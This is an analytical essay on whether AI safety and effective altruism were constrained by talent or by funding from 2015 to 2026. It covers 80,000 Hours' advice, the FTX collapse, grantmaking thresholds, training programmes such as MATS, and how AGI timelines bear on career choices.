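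The number of vacancies also affects how hard a hire is to replace. One organisation told 80,000 Hours that it had many similarly good candidates and found it hard to choose, but it was hiring ten people at once. In the log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates is only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. Open Philanthropy hired five analysts, so the fifth was probably much easier to replace than the first, though candidates with offers seldom know how they ranked.

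Wiblin did not know which distribution was right. Some evidence suggested output was normally distributed even in complex jobs such as medicine, though he suspected academic research was more unequal. Real gaps are also likely to be smaller than the model's, because unsuitable people tend not to apply and employers misjudge those who do. As *How much does performance differ between people?* points out, a recruiter needs to know how much *predicted* performance varies. Open Philanthropy often needed two months of full-time work to form a view, so applicants' CVs and tests could have shown it only part of the real difference between them.

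The same hiring round does suggest that it was worth seeking more applicants. Muehlhauser judged that three of the five people hired would "plausibly" not have applied without encouragement, though he used the word for any chance of 25 per cent or more. If even one of them would not have applied, Open Philanthropy gained by encouraging more applications when it already had 100 strong candidates.

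The model is less encouraging for an individual applicant. Someone two standard deviations above average would be the best of ten applicants about four times in five, but the best of 100 only one time in ten. 80,000 Hours still advised people to apply for jobs they didn't expect to get, because hiring is partly random, many people underestimate themselves, and a job is usually worth many times the effort of applying. The last reason is weaker when one application takes 50 hours.

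### An outside check

In March 2020, *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* examined which organisations really lacked people. The writer had spent a year on a data-science course because of 80,000 Hours' advice about career capital, and was about to study statistics to apply for research jobs. The analysis counted an organisation as talent constrained if it was actively hiring for a skill and couldn't find people who had it.

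Most of the organisations examined failed this test. Open Philanthropy and the Effective Altruism Foundation had found the people they wanted. Hurford, who co-founded the nonprofit Rethink Charity, reported turning away strong senior applicants. The charity The Life You Can Save needed money to hire more staff.

The essay found the clearest shortage in disentanglement research on AI policy. In September 2017 Carrick Flynn, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, had written that most other AI policy work was essentially on hold until this research advanced, and that even extremely talented people could not contribute directly before then. Three months earlier, 80,000 Hours had advertised the world's "desperate need" for AI strategists and policy experts. A reader who answered that appeal but lacked the rare ability to do disentanglement research would have found little to do.

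The essay is useful because it covers what employers did as well as what they said in a survey, but it includes few hiring rounds and none for technical AI safety researchers. Its author later admitted using "talent constrained" inconsistently. A friend who reviewed the essay made much the same objection about pay as Naik had in 2014.

A revised version, *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, includes a contrary example. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities, received 140 applications for about 20 places in 2019 but filled only 17. It would have accepted more people if they had been better. The next year it received about 2,000 applications and expected to find more good founders than it could fund. So an employer can reject most applicants and still have empty places, and the shortage can disappear within a year.

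80,000 Hours replied that the number of applicants is a poor measure of how constrained an organisation is, and that organisations focused on the long-term future had the greatest shortage of people. It also pointed to government. The essay's author agreed that AI policy in the United States was really short of people, because the Defense Department's new Joint AI Center was reportedly looking for up to 200. This was better evidence than most earlier claims had, because it included a specific employer and a number of jobs.

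### From talent to people above the bar

Todd later presented the change of wording as part of a longer history. In the podcast *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), he described three stages in the movement's growth. In about 2012 it needed money. Salaries at 80,000 Hours were around £15,000, so $100,000 would have paid for four people. Large donors then arrived, and the movement needed talented people, even junior ones without special training. By 2020 it mainly needed specialists and the capacity to find, assess, train and manage everyone else. Todd thought a new graduate with no particular skills might find it a little harder to get a job than in 2016, and that coordination might be the next thing to run short.

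This account agrees with much of what Muehlhauser, Kulveit and Raemon had argued. It also implies that the 2015 advice was right when Todd gave it and went out of date as people followed it. That is probably true of some generalist and operations jobs. It is less convincing for AI safety research, where the first large grant competition had already rejected seven in eight applicants in 2015.

Todd still thought technical AI safety was very short of people. DeepMind, OpenAI and several nonprofits had money to hire, and anyone above a certain level of skill could usually get a job. He inferred that Open Philanthropy also lacked people who could do useful research straight away, because it had billions of dollars but hired only a few of the 12 people it tried out. Muehlhauser had put more weight on the lack of training materials and the poorly defined work. Both explanations fit the facts, but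 they lead to different advice. If researchers who can start straight away are scarce, an ambitious graduate should try to become one. But if the shortage is of training, the graduate may do better to learn the job somewhere else, and the movement should develop managers before it recruits more beginners.

The rewording saved the argument by narrowing it, since AI safety can need field-defining researchers even while hundreds of able people fail to find jobs in it. The narrower claim is also harder to refute, because almost any employer would like better candidates than it has. Testing it would require figures on posts that stayed empty despite a competitive salary, and Todd's clarification gave none for AI safety research.

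The new version did not settle what most readers should do, because that still depended on their own chance of succeeding. Todd still told people who might fit these roles to consider them first. But he now also advised them to test their fit without committing much, keep a good backup plan and probably not quit their jobs, because they would most likely not succeed. For people whose skills did not match, 80,000 Hours continued to recommend building career capital and earning to give.

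## 2021–2024: Funding swings and the growth of training programmes

For a few years after 2017, Todd thought he might have been wrong to forecast in 2015 that funding would keep growing faster than the number of people in effective altruism. No new donor as large as Moskovitz and Tuna had appeared, which gave the number of people a chance to catch up. Then technology shares and cryptocurrencies rose sharply. In July 2021 he wrote for 80,000 Hours that the funding overhang, the committed money beyond what existing people and organisations could spend well, was larger than in 2015. By November 2022 much of the money was gone, and by mid-2023 grantmakers were turning away AI safety researchers they wanted to support.

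### Todd's estimate of the overhang

Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, up from about $10 billion in 2015. About $39 billion of it belonged to Moskovitz and Tuna and to the founders of FTX, which had not existed in 2015. He estimated that the movement had about 7,400 active members, around 2,600 of them highly committed, and thought it had been growing by 10 to 20 per cent a year. He called all these figures extremely rough and said most were off the top of his head.

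He illustrated the overhang with partly invented numbers. Suppose donors employ 30 per cent of the movement's members at $100,000 each, and can spend 2 per cent of their wealth every year without running it down. If *F* is the committed money in dollars and *N* the number of people, the yearly overhang is

$$0.02F - 30{,}000N$$

With roughly the 2015 figures of $10 billion and 2,500 people, donors could spend $200 million a year but would need only $75 million for salaries, leaving an overhang of $125 million. With the 2021 figures of $50 billion and 7,500 people, the overhang rises to $775 million.

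Very little of the fortune counted in this calculation was available. The movement was giving away about $420 million a year, roughly 1 per cent of the total. Open Philanthropy had deliberately kept its grants level for several years while it built up its staff. Much of the rest was in assets that the owners could not sell quickly without driving down the price. Todd also warned that FTX could easily lose 80 per cent of its value in a crash.

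It is also doubtful how far the overhang applied to AI safety. In 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), Todd estimated that AI risk received $40 million in 2019 and had 430 highly engaged people working on it. He valued a year of each person's work at $100,000, or $43 million in total, and so called AI "balanced". The valuation was a guess that he thought could be wrong by a factor of ten, but comparing causes doesn't require it. On Todd's figures, funding was much higher relative to the number of people in biosecurity, at about $427,000 per person, than in AI, at about $93,000.

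He thought the movement most needed people who could think of ways to spend large sums, run big projects or evaluate grants. He typically valued one more person who was good at this as highly as a donor giving over $3 million a year, and often over $10 million. For supporting staff, such as research assistants and machine-learning engineers, his figure was $400,000 to $4 million. Yet he counted only about 40 suitable vacancies in two months on the 80,000 Hours job board, or perhaps 240 a year, and thought about 1,000 members were early in their careers and looking for such jobs. That is about one vacancy a year for every four members looking, without counting applicants from outside the movement.

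Todd said FTX was arguably a "huge vindication" of earning to give. But he concluded that the new money made an additional donor less valuable, and he encouraged people who were already earning to give to consider switching. He expected the funding overhang to last at least five years.

### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund announced that it would distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle distribute $1 billion. Sam Bankman-Fried provided most of the money. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran the fund, and MacAskill was on its small team.

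The fund tried to work around the shortage of grantmakers people had complained about in 2019. It gave more than 100 people, whom it called regrantors, their own budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and it usually decided on their recommendations within 72 hours. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 went to AI. They were worth $20 million, half of what Todd thought the field had received in 2019, and regrantors had recommended 60 of them.

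The fund also invited anyone to apply. It received about 1,700 applications in three weeks and funded 69, or 4 per cent. Money was more plentiful then than ever before, so a high rejection rate does not prove that a field lacks money. It may mean that few proposals are good, or that a small staff has to judge a large number of them quickly.

Markets fell that spring, and in July Todd's *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'* recommended replacing the term, which he had helped to popularise, with the idea of a bar, meaning how cost-effective a project must be to deserve support. More money lowers the bar and less money raises it, but money never becomes useless. Todd guessed that the bar for causes concerned with the long-term future had fallen from 10 units in 2015 to 2 and then risen to 3. In *What I mean by "funding overhang"*, Cotton-Barratt (2022) defended using the term for an imbalance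 between the flow of people who want to do projects and the flow of money to pay for them.

One commenter saw this as part of a pattern in which 80,000 Hours would publish an engaging article for a wide audience, with advice that suited only a few of its readers, and later publish another saying that people had taken the idea too far. Todd agreed that something like this had happened. He thought earning to give was the earliest and most damaging case, but doubted that anyone had chosen the wrong career because of the word "overhang".

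In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not pay them. Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried's wealth, which analysts had put at $24 billion earlier in the year, had almost entirely disappeared. The whole team at the FTX Future Fund resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already promised. Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder, said in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it would raise its own bar for funding, though it still expected to spend billions of dollars on its long-term causes.

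Even after this, Todd's formula would have shown an overhang. By late 2022 the movement's committed wealth had fallen roughly 55 per cent from its 2021 level, since Moskovitz's shares had dropped too. The same fall would reduce the $50 billion in the example to $22.5 billion, which would yield $450 million a year against a salary bill of $225 million. The overhang would still have been nearly twice as large as in 2015.

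### Good applicants without grants

By contrast, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, became more selective. Its managers score each application from −5 to +5 and fund those whose average score is above a threshold. According to a post on the EA Forum, the threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, rose to 2.5 when FTX collapsed, and reached 2.9 in the summer of 2023 because the fund was running out of cash.

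The post describes a common type of applicant: a student or recent graduate of an Ivy League or comparable university who asks for six to twelve months' support to try a research project that a mentor likes but the fund's managers don't find compelling. The applicant shows signs of commitment and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. Linch Zhang, one of the managers, thought the median application of this kind was just good enough to fund before November 2022 and slightly too weak afterwards. Such applicants are close to the typical reader of 80,000 Hours, and whether they could start work on AI safety depended on the month they applied.

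Stronger candidates also risked being turned down. The managers wrote fictional examples that blended real applications. In one, a gifted new graduate with a master's in machine learning needed $75,000 to spend nine months testing AI models with a senior researcher. The fund would have paid for this at a threshold of 2.5 but might well have refused at 2.9.

In an appeal on the EA Forum that August, the fund said it wanted to give out $1 million a month. It expected to receive $2.1 million over the next six months, including matching money from Open Philanthropy, which left it $4.1 million short after some running costs. Lawrence Chan, who had just assessed a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund between a third and a half of them. Oliver Habryka said part of the backlog came from participants in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He said they wanted to continue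 the research they had started there, and that their applications were better than usual.

Lightspeed Grants, a new funder, had the same difficulty. It received about 600 requests totalling around $150 million. One evaluator identified $15 million to $20 million of grants that would have met the standard of earlier years, but according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the final recommendations came to $9.62 million. *Alignment grantmaking is funding-limited right now*, a post from mid-2023, concluded that the field had switched within a month or two from a shortage of people to a shortage of money. The post relied mostly on word of mouth, but the two funders' figures support its conclusion.

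The worst of the squeeze was over by mid-September. Donors had by then given the Long-Term Future Fund about $1.1 million, which the matching money raised to $3.3 million, and Zhang no longer considered the fund badly short of money for the next six months. But it did not return to its old pace of grantmaking. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report that in the 11 months to March 2024 it paid out $5.4 million, or about $490,000 a month, and accepted 19 per cent of applications. In the previous 16 months, which the fund's *April 2023* (2023) covers, it had accepted 37 per cent. An increase in irrelevant applications probably explains some of the fall.

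These events are hard to reconcile with a general claim that AI safety was short of people and not of money. In the summer of 2023, $75,000 could have bought nine months of work from a researcher whom grantmakers wanted to support. The money was therefore worth at least as much as the researcher, so this was not a talent constraint by Todd's 2015 definition. Todd could fairly reply that his 2018 list of bottlenecks named research leaders and other specialists, who were still scarce during the funding squeeze. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, was short of people to assess grants and had only one full-time employee. But a young person choosing a career needed to know about entry-level work, where money was now scarcer than people.

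Open Philanthropy could also have covered the missing $4.1 million many times over, so it is odd to call this a lack of money. It offered to match other people's donations instead, partly because both sides wanted the fund to be more independent. Only a few institutions could pass money on to individuals, and one of the largest had just collapsed. Someone who read Todd's article in July 2021 and spent two years retraining would have finished in the middle of the squeeze, which they could not have predicted from the movement's total wealth.

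### How training programmes select, teach and place people

Applicants kept coming partly because training programmes had grown. These programmes addressed the shortage of time from experienced staff that Muehlhauser and Raemon had described. BlueDot Impact, ARENA and MATS take people at different stages.

BlueDot's introductory courses are online. Participants read set material each week and discuss it in small groups with a facilitator. The main course grew out of AGI Safety Fundamentals, whose curriculum Richard Ngo wrote. Courses like this can take many people because the facilitators don't have to be leading researchers.

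ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is for people who can already program. Each cohort of around 30 spends four or five weeks in London working through exercises in pairs. Participants build a small language model, study what happens inside it, train an agent by reinforcement learning, and finish with their own project. With teachers and fellow students, they learn roughly what Daniel Ziegler had taught himself before joining OpenAI.

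MATS supplies research experience. The Long-Term Future Fund gave it $316,000 at an early stage, when it was an eight-week programme that paired promising researchers with well-known mentors. By 2023 it worked as follows:

1. Candidates apply to particular mentors, who set their own questions or test tasks and choose whom to supervise.
2. The successful ones, called scholars, spend about ten weeks in Berkeley on a research project. Their mentor advises on the research, and a research manager helps them plan it and keep it moving.
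3. They present their results. Those with promising projects can apply for an extension of several months.
4. They look for a job, apply for a grant to work independently, start an organisation or go back to university.

MATS had 60 scholars and 15 mentors in summer 2023, and 63 scholars and 20 mentors the following winter. With three or four scholars per mentor, it could double its intake only by finding twice as many senior researchers or by halving the attention each scholar received. Training programmes therefore use experienced people's time efficiently but still need a lot of it.

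Training programmes also help employers choose whom to hire. After ten weeks at MATS, a mentor has seen about as much of a scholar's work as Open Philanthropy needed to see in its 2018 trials, and a future employer can ask the mentor about it. Carl Shulman had described banks and law firms using a similar method.

MATS could not guarantee the last step, which in 2023 often depended on a grant. Funders had begun to compare other applicants with its graduates. When Gabriel Mukobi asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $40,680 to cover nine months of a master's degree at Stanford, the managers compared him with MATS graduates who were borderline for funding. They thought he was better at setting his own direction than the median graduate, and that he would have more support at a university than working alone, although he might get less guidance on AI safety. Mukobi produced several publications,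 finished early and got into four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to.

Some independent researchers the fund supported did work that established researchers took seriously. Logan Smith, a newcomer, received $40,000 every six months and worked with others on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Anthropic published similar work at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues believed that Anthropic later hired some of the fund's grantees in this area, and they counted the technique among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior researcher who saw a draft strongly disagreed, and thought Anthropic's version was much more valuable because only it had convinced others that the approach was worth extending.

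### What alumni figures measure

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing about hiring in the field, MATS reports that 80 per cent of its participants before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10 per cent founded AI safety organisations. Chris Clay compiled outcomes from several programmes and also arrived at around 80 per cent, but gave reasons to distrust the number. The review argued that the true figure for all advanced fellowships was unlikely to be much higher and might well be lower, especially for short or remote ones, because MATS is prestigious and may place people more easily.

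The figure is good evidence that MATS graduates were employable. It doesn't measure counterfactual impact, because many of the same people might have entered the field anyway. Suppose a programme trains 100 people and 80 of them end up in AI safety. If 60 would have done so without it, the programme added 20 people. If half of those 20 took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, it added ten. (All of these numbers except the 80 are invented.)

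A programme can even raise its placement rate while doing less good. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that participants who are less committed at the start are less likely to stay in AI safety, but the programme makes more difference when they do. If 50 of 100 such people end up in the field and ten would have done so without the programme, it has added 40, twice as many as the programme with the 80 per cent placement rate. A funder that rewarded programmes for their placement rates would favour the one that added fewer people.

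Counting people also misses any effect on how well they work. A scholar who would have entered the field anyway may arrive a year earlier or choose a better problem. A 2024 MATS report points to a significant counterfactual impact, but a programme can't observe what its alumni would have done without it. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more convincing, but it would be difficult at MATS, where mentors choose separately and there is no single cut-off score.

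### The kinds of researcher that technical teams wanted

In 2024 MATS also published a study of what employers needed, based on 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others in AI safety. It sorted researchers into three types. Connectors start new research directions by linking theory to experiments. Iterators run the experiments, learn quickly from the results and try again. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to contribute to it but are most useful for managing people and projects and helping others do more.

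The type in greatest demand varied with the organisation's size. Groups with fewer than 10 staff and safety teams at the large AI companies mostly wanted Iterators. Growing organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers even more than Iterators, possibly because their founders could no longer supervise everyone. This fits the complaints about a shortage of managers in the 2019 leaders' survey.

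The study is more useful than a general statement that the field lacks technical talent. Todd's 2018 list included researchers able to do work that "defines the field", so a good experimentalist who couldn't invent a research agenda might have concluded that AI safety had no place for them. The interviews suggest that many teams wanted such people. But they record what employers said they wanted, not how many vacancies there were or how long each stayed open. MATS also had an interest in the result, since it trains Iterators. Its interviews from 2025 and 2026 put more weight on seniority.

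### Leaders' answers in 2024

Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders who mainly work on building the effective altruism movement. It improved on the questions that 80,000 Hours had regretted by asking leaders how much money would make up for hiring the second-best applicant in a typical hiring round instead of the best, and how much would make up for leaving the job empty.

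| Average compensation | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| For hiring the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| For leaving the job empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

The second-choice applicant would therefore have supplied about two-thirds of the value of the hire, so the person who got the job added only the remaining third. If the Google engineer who donates $125,000 a year were an employer's first choice for a junior job, taking it would be worth less to that employer than one year of donations. Taking a senior job would be worth between three and four years of donations. These estimates don't count any good the runner-up does elsewhere.

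The median leader valued the second-choice candidate for a junior job at $95,000. Rethink Priorities noted that this is close to the cost of making a hire, so employing that person may often not be worthwhile.

The leaders also wanted money, and their organisations could together have used another $86 million over the following year before an extra dollar became half as effective. They rated leadership and strategy highest among skills, at an average of 6.8 out of 7, and rated many technical skills lower. They agreed most strongly that AI safety should include many more people who are not effective altruists, whereas in 2015 Todd had wanted every recruit to have an effective altruist mindset.

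The answers about hiring should be treated with caution, because respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey and some found these questions too difficult. The organisers had also invited people with a particular focus on the movement's public image and funding, few of whom would have been recruiting AI safety researchers.

### How many people worked on AI safety

Estimates of the size of the field use different methods and count different people. In a 2018 talk quoted in *How can each cause area in EA become well-represented?*, Ben Garfinkel of the Future of Humanity Institute guessed that fewer than 100 people worked on technical AI safety or governance. Todd scaled up a survey to reach his figure of 430 for 2019, which covered committed effective altruists who said they were working on AI. That definition would exclude a researcher with no interest in the movement but include someone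 who ran a student group about AI risk. The two figures are a year apart, and most of the difference is probably due to definitions.

Stephen McAleese estimated that there were about 300 AI safety researchers and that their number was growing by 28 per cent a year, according to a summary in the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *EA Forum*. At that rate there would be around 1,500 in 2030. In 2025 McAleese again estimated the number of people at each organisation in the field, and the total came to about 600 in technical work and 500 in governance and other roles. Three years of growth at 28 per cent would have turned 300 researchers into 630, so the forecast held up well, though the same person made both counts in much the same way. Such counts tend to miss academics and independent researchers, and they depend on how many of an AI company's staff one regards as working on safety.

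Effective altruists' attention had moved in the same direction. Todd's impression in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024) was that, by May 2024, more than 60 per cent of the movement's resources for catastrophic risks were going to AI or to problems that follow from it.

According to McAleese's figures, technical AI safety gained about 100 people a year between 2022 and 2025. MATS trained 123 scholars in its summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 programmes. The comparison is inexact because some scholars already worked in the field, some went into governance, and a few of the new jobs replaced people who had left. But MATS alone was already training about as many researchers in a year as the whole technical field was adding. By 2026, fellowships together expected to produce at least 2,000 graduates a year.

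## 2025–2026: Career advice reorganised around AGI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) announced on the EA Forum that it would focus its new work on helping people prepare the world for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but its programmes had varied widely in how much attention they gave it. It now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so there was still time to influence them, and 80,000 Hours thought it could bring in more people in time to do so.

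These arguments concern urgency and how few people worked on the problem. 80,000 Hours gave no figures on posts that safety employers couldn't fill, so the shortage of people remained a background assumption.

Part of the evidence for 2030 was a forecast on the prediction website Metaculus. A commenter objected that an AI system could satisfy the Metaculus question by passing tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person. None of this would show that it could do a job lasting weeks or learn new tasks as fast as people do. 80,000 Hours' chief executive agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy for AGI. He had included it mainly to show how far expectations had moved since March 2022, when the same forecast pointed to about 2057.

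In January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" in the website version of its announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, which had until then given the same year as the Forum post. In a footnote, it said it still considered 2030 plausible but now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period a probability above one half.

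### What 80,000 Hours changed

The 80,000 Hours podcast changed most. About 12 of its 38 main episodes in 2024 had been about AI, and staff tentatively expected the share to rise to around 80 per cent over the next two years. The organisation also expected to publish no new articles on topics unrelated to making AGI go well. Advisers' work changed less because they already gave priority to people interested in AI. The organisation also planned to expand its headhunting.

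The job board continued to list other work but became more selective about global health, animal welfare and climate change. Jobs in biosecurity and nuclear security still counted as relevant. Staff judged possible projects by how much they would help AI go better, and a project on engineered pandemics could do well by that standard even if it had little to do with AI.

80,000 Hours kept its old articles online, though it said it might promote them less. It also went ahead with a new edition of its general career guide, for which it already had a publisher. It still didn't think that everyone who wanted to do as much good as possible should work on AI.

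### The loss of a neutral adviser

In one of the most popular replies, a commenter, Rockwell, welcomed the new direction but wanted 80,000 Hours to pursue it under another name and keep at least a small version of the old organisation. 80,000 Hours had spent 13 years building trust and a high search ranking, which newer groups could not quickly replace. Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours answered that staff had considered a separate website and might still create one. But the existing site didn't show how urgent they thought AI was, and they wanted to tell their existing audience.

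One other commenter argued that effective altruism needed an adviser covering every cause and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate. Another replied that the same was true of AI, because the movement needed a good adviser on AI careers quickly and perhaps only 80,000 Hours could provide one in time. If both are right, the disagreement depends on which gap another organisation could fill sooner.

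80,000 Hours had also been less neutral than it appeared. An organiser of the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago said that organisers had already felt uncomfortable sending new members there for general career advice, because it leaned so heavily towards AI. Another commenter thought it was far better for 80,000 Hours to be honest about where its advice led. This seems right as far as readers' interests go, because a student who knows an adviser's priorities can allow for them or go elsewhere.

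Some people would now have no obvious place to go for career advice, and AI safety could also lose recruits. Romain, who had managed the French translation of the career guide, had found 80,000 Hours while looking for ways to do good at work. He read on, came to see existential risk as a top priority, and made AI the largest part of his donations. He would probably have skipped a site about AI. Another commenter cited survey results in which about 30 per cent of effective altruists said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their preferred cause.

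Arden Koehler, who led 80,000 Hours' work on its website, accepted that the audience might shrink. She hoped a more urgent message would attract new people, including older people the previous approach had not reached. 80,000 Hours had doubted in 2018 that it could ever interest many senior people, so attracting them would be a large gain. Neither side had figures on how many recruits to AI safety arrive through other causes, so the size of the loss was a guess.

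Another commenter asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' credibility if AI progress stalled at an impressive but not transformative level. Koehler replied that its reputation might suffer, but that slower progress would probably be better for the world, and she would still be glad to have given her honest and uncertain view. A wrong forecast would also hurt readers who had given up a long training because of it, and Koehler said staff would warn people that such a choice was a bet.

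80,000 Hours promised to identify signs that its strategy was failing and to revisit its goals after 2025, but it set a "reasonably high threshold" for reversing the overall approach and named no date or measurement that would make it change course. Critics therefore had no agreed way to tell whether the strategy had failed. In 2026, 80,000 Hours pushed back its estimate of when AGI would arrive, but it changed only its wording and kept the strategy. That was consistent, since a high chance of AGI by 2035 would also justify the focus, but it shows how far expectations can move without triggering a review that outsiders can follow.

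### Other advisers

80,000 Hours directed people with other priorities to Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. Conor, who worked on the 80,000 Hours job board, said that, roughly, 80,000 Hours covered existential risk, Probably Good covered global health and Animal Advocacy Careers covered farmed animals. Probably Good comes closest to replacing the old 80,000 Hours because it advises people who haven't yet chosen a cause. One commenter who worked on AI safety had been reluctant to recommend it but thought its website had improved a great deal.

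The mid-career clients of High Impact Professionals and Successif already have skills and contacts that a student would need years to acquire, which matters more if there is little time before AGI.

BlueDot Impact had also moved its courses from biosecurity towards AI, according to *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI* (2025). The post's pseudonymous writer, BiologyTranslated, had left clinical medicine for biosecurity after finding 80,000 Hours' list of problems and getting its career coaching. BiologyTranslated was not sure the new strategy was wrong but complained that 80,000 Hours had not given the advance warning that would have let groups such as Probably Good prepare.

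University groups improvised their own ways of advising newcomers. The Chicago organiser expected to stop sending them to 80,000 Hours for advice. An organiser at another university had already made two conversations with a mentor compulsory in the introductory course, using a planning sheet copied from 80,000 Hours.

A career adviser that covers many fields can more easily tell someone that AI safety doesn't suit them, because it can suggest something else. 80,000 Hours still had its old articles on other options, but they would gradually go out of date. A graduate who had already been turned down for several AI safety jobs was therefore likely to get a better second opinion from Probably Good.

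### How timelines affect the value of training

Benjamin Todd's book *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good* came out on 26 May 2026, ten years after the first edition, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*. 80,000 Hours (2026) described it as a completely revised version of the career guide with a large new section on AI. Todd's top priorities in the book are preventing people from losing control of AI systems and preventing a few people from using AI to seize extreme power. But most of the book covers general methods for choosing a career, and Todd meant it to be useful to readers who disagree with him about AI. In an interview at the Hoover Institution, he described a career as a series of next steps, each of which should teach people more about what suits them.

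This gradual approach is harder to follow if the world may change completely within a few years. Todd took that possibility seriously. He argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that month that once AI can do AI research, each leading company could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers. The research group Forethought considered it quite plausible that they would make five years of progress in one. Some of the forecasters Todd most respected gave a 10 per cent chance that this would begin in 2026, and Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028.

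Todd suggested planning around three scenarios:

- **Short:** the companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows in about 2028 to 2030.
- **Medium:** shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s.
- **Long:** the current methods stop working or become too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

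Training is more valuable when AGI is further away, because people have longer to use it. An example with invented values shows how much. A graduate in late 2026 can either start work as a research engineer or take a five-year doctorate and then lead research. A year of the engineer's work is worth one unit, a year of doctoral study is worth half a unit, since students do some useful research, and a year as a research lead is worth three. In this example, the graduate's work stops mattering when AGI arrives.

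| Scenario | AGI arrives | Units from starting now | Units from the doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2029 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Medium | 2034 | 8 | 11.5 |
| Long | 2051 | 25 | 62.5 |

If *b* is the yearly value of a research lead and *d* that of a doctoral student, the doctorate does more good when the number of years until AGI exceeds

$$\frac{5(b-d)}{b-1}$$

Here the threshold is six and a quarter years, or early 2033. It rises to ten years if the doctorate makes the graduate only one and a half times as productive as an engineer. 80,000 Hours warns that applicants to doctoral programmes may first have to spend a year or two as research assistants. If the graduate needs two such years, also worth half a unit each, the threshold becomes eight and three-quarter years and starting now is the better choice in the medium scenario.

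Nobody knows which scenario will occur, so the graduate has to weigh them by probability. Suppose the short scenario has a 30 per cent chance, the medium 40 per cent and the long 30 per cent, which is compatible with what 80,000 Hours says it believes. The doctorate then averages 23.8 units, compared with 11.6 for starting now. Nearly all the difference comes from the long scenario, in which the research lead has two decades to work.

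Some people argue for acting as if the short scenario were certain, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would count for more. On these figures, starting now would be the better choice overall only if a year's work in that scenario were worth at least 28 times a year's work in the others. If the graduate ignores the long scenario because other people would have decades to solve the problem, the multiple falls to about three. Two people who agree on the likely date of AGI can therefore disagree about the doctorate because only one of them thinks the long scenario needs their help.

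#### Students and established people

Todd thought the choice of which scenario to plan for should depend on age. In the short scenario, a student who has just started college may not graduate before AGI arrives and can do little about it. But ten years spent rising through a government might make the same person 10 or 100 times as useful. He therefore thought students should lean towards the medium scenario, even though AGI might arrive before they are ready. People who are already established gain less from further preparation and can concentrate on the short scenario.

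Todd said the best year to aim for is the one in which a person's rising ability crosses the falling value of each person's work on AI. Strictly, it is the year in which the product of the two is largest, so it is worth waiting as long as ability grows proportionally faster than the value of the work falls. His range for the young official, a tenfold to hundredfold increase over ten years, is equivalent to 26 to 58 per cent a year. In 2018, leaders' answers had implied that a recruit must become 41 per cent more valuable to justify each year of delay. By that standard, the official should wait if Todd's higher figure is right, but not if the lower one is. His general point about age doesn't depend on these figures.

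Todd concluded that most people should not act as if only the next three years matter, but that they should feel more urgency than they would have ten years earlier.

#### The advice on doctorates

The change of strategy hardly affected 80,000 Hours' advice on technical research. In both an earlier version on the EA Forum, from about 2023, and the version on its website in August 2026, 80,000 Hours used the same passage to argue that the choice of a PhD "doesn't depend (much) on timelines". It also considered it plausible in both that AI will transform society by the end of the 2030s. The later version dates the estimate of 300 technical researchers to 2022 and refers to AI developers as companies instead of labs, but the case for a PhD is unchanged.

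80,000 Hours gives several reasons for this advice. Jobs differ so much in value, and people differ so much in how well they suit each job, that finding a good fit probably matters more than avoiding a few years' delay. A PhD student with a good supervisor and topic may do research as valuable as any work they would do in an early job. Students can also leave a PhD fairly easily if it becomes clear that AGI is close.

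The reasoning is sound for someone who has a well-matched supervisor and would otherwise take a poor job, but it is weaker as a general rule. In the example above, assuming AGI arrives in 2029 rather than 2034 reverses the answer, even though the graduate's abilities are the same. The option to leave helps only if the warning comes early enough, and after two years as a student the graduate may still have to find an employer. 80,000 Hours also notes that engineers can become research leads without a doctorate, which makes starting now better than it appears in the table for anyone who can get a suitable job.

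### The longer list of recommended careers

By September 2026 the menu of 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed nine careers focused on AI:

- technical safety research
- governance and policy
- security
- hardware, meaning expertise in the chips on which AI runs
- safety and governance work related to China
- fieldbuilding, or recruiting, training and supporting other people in AI safety
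- advocacy
- grantmaking
- macrostrategy, or research on which of the large questions raised by AI matter most

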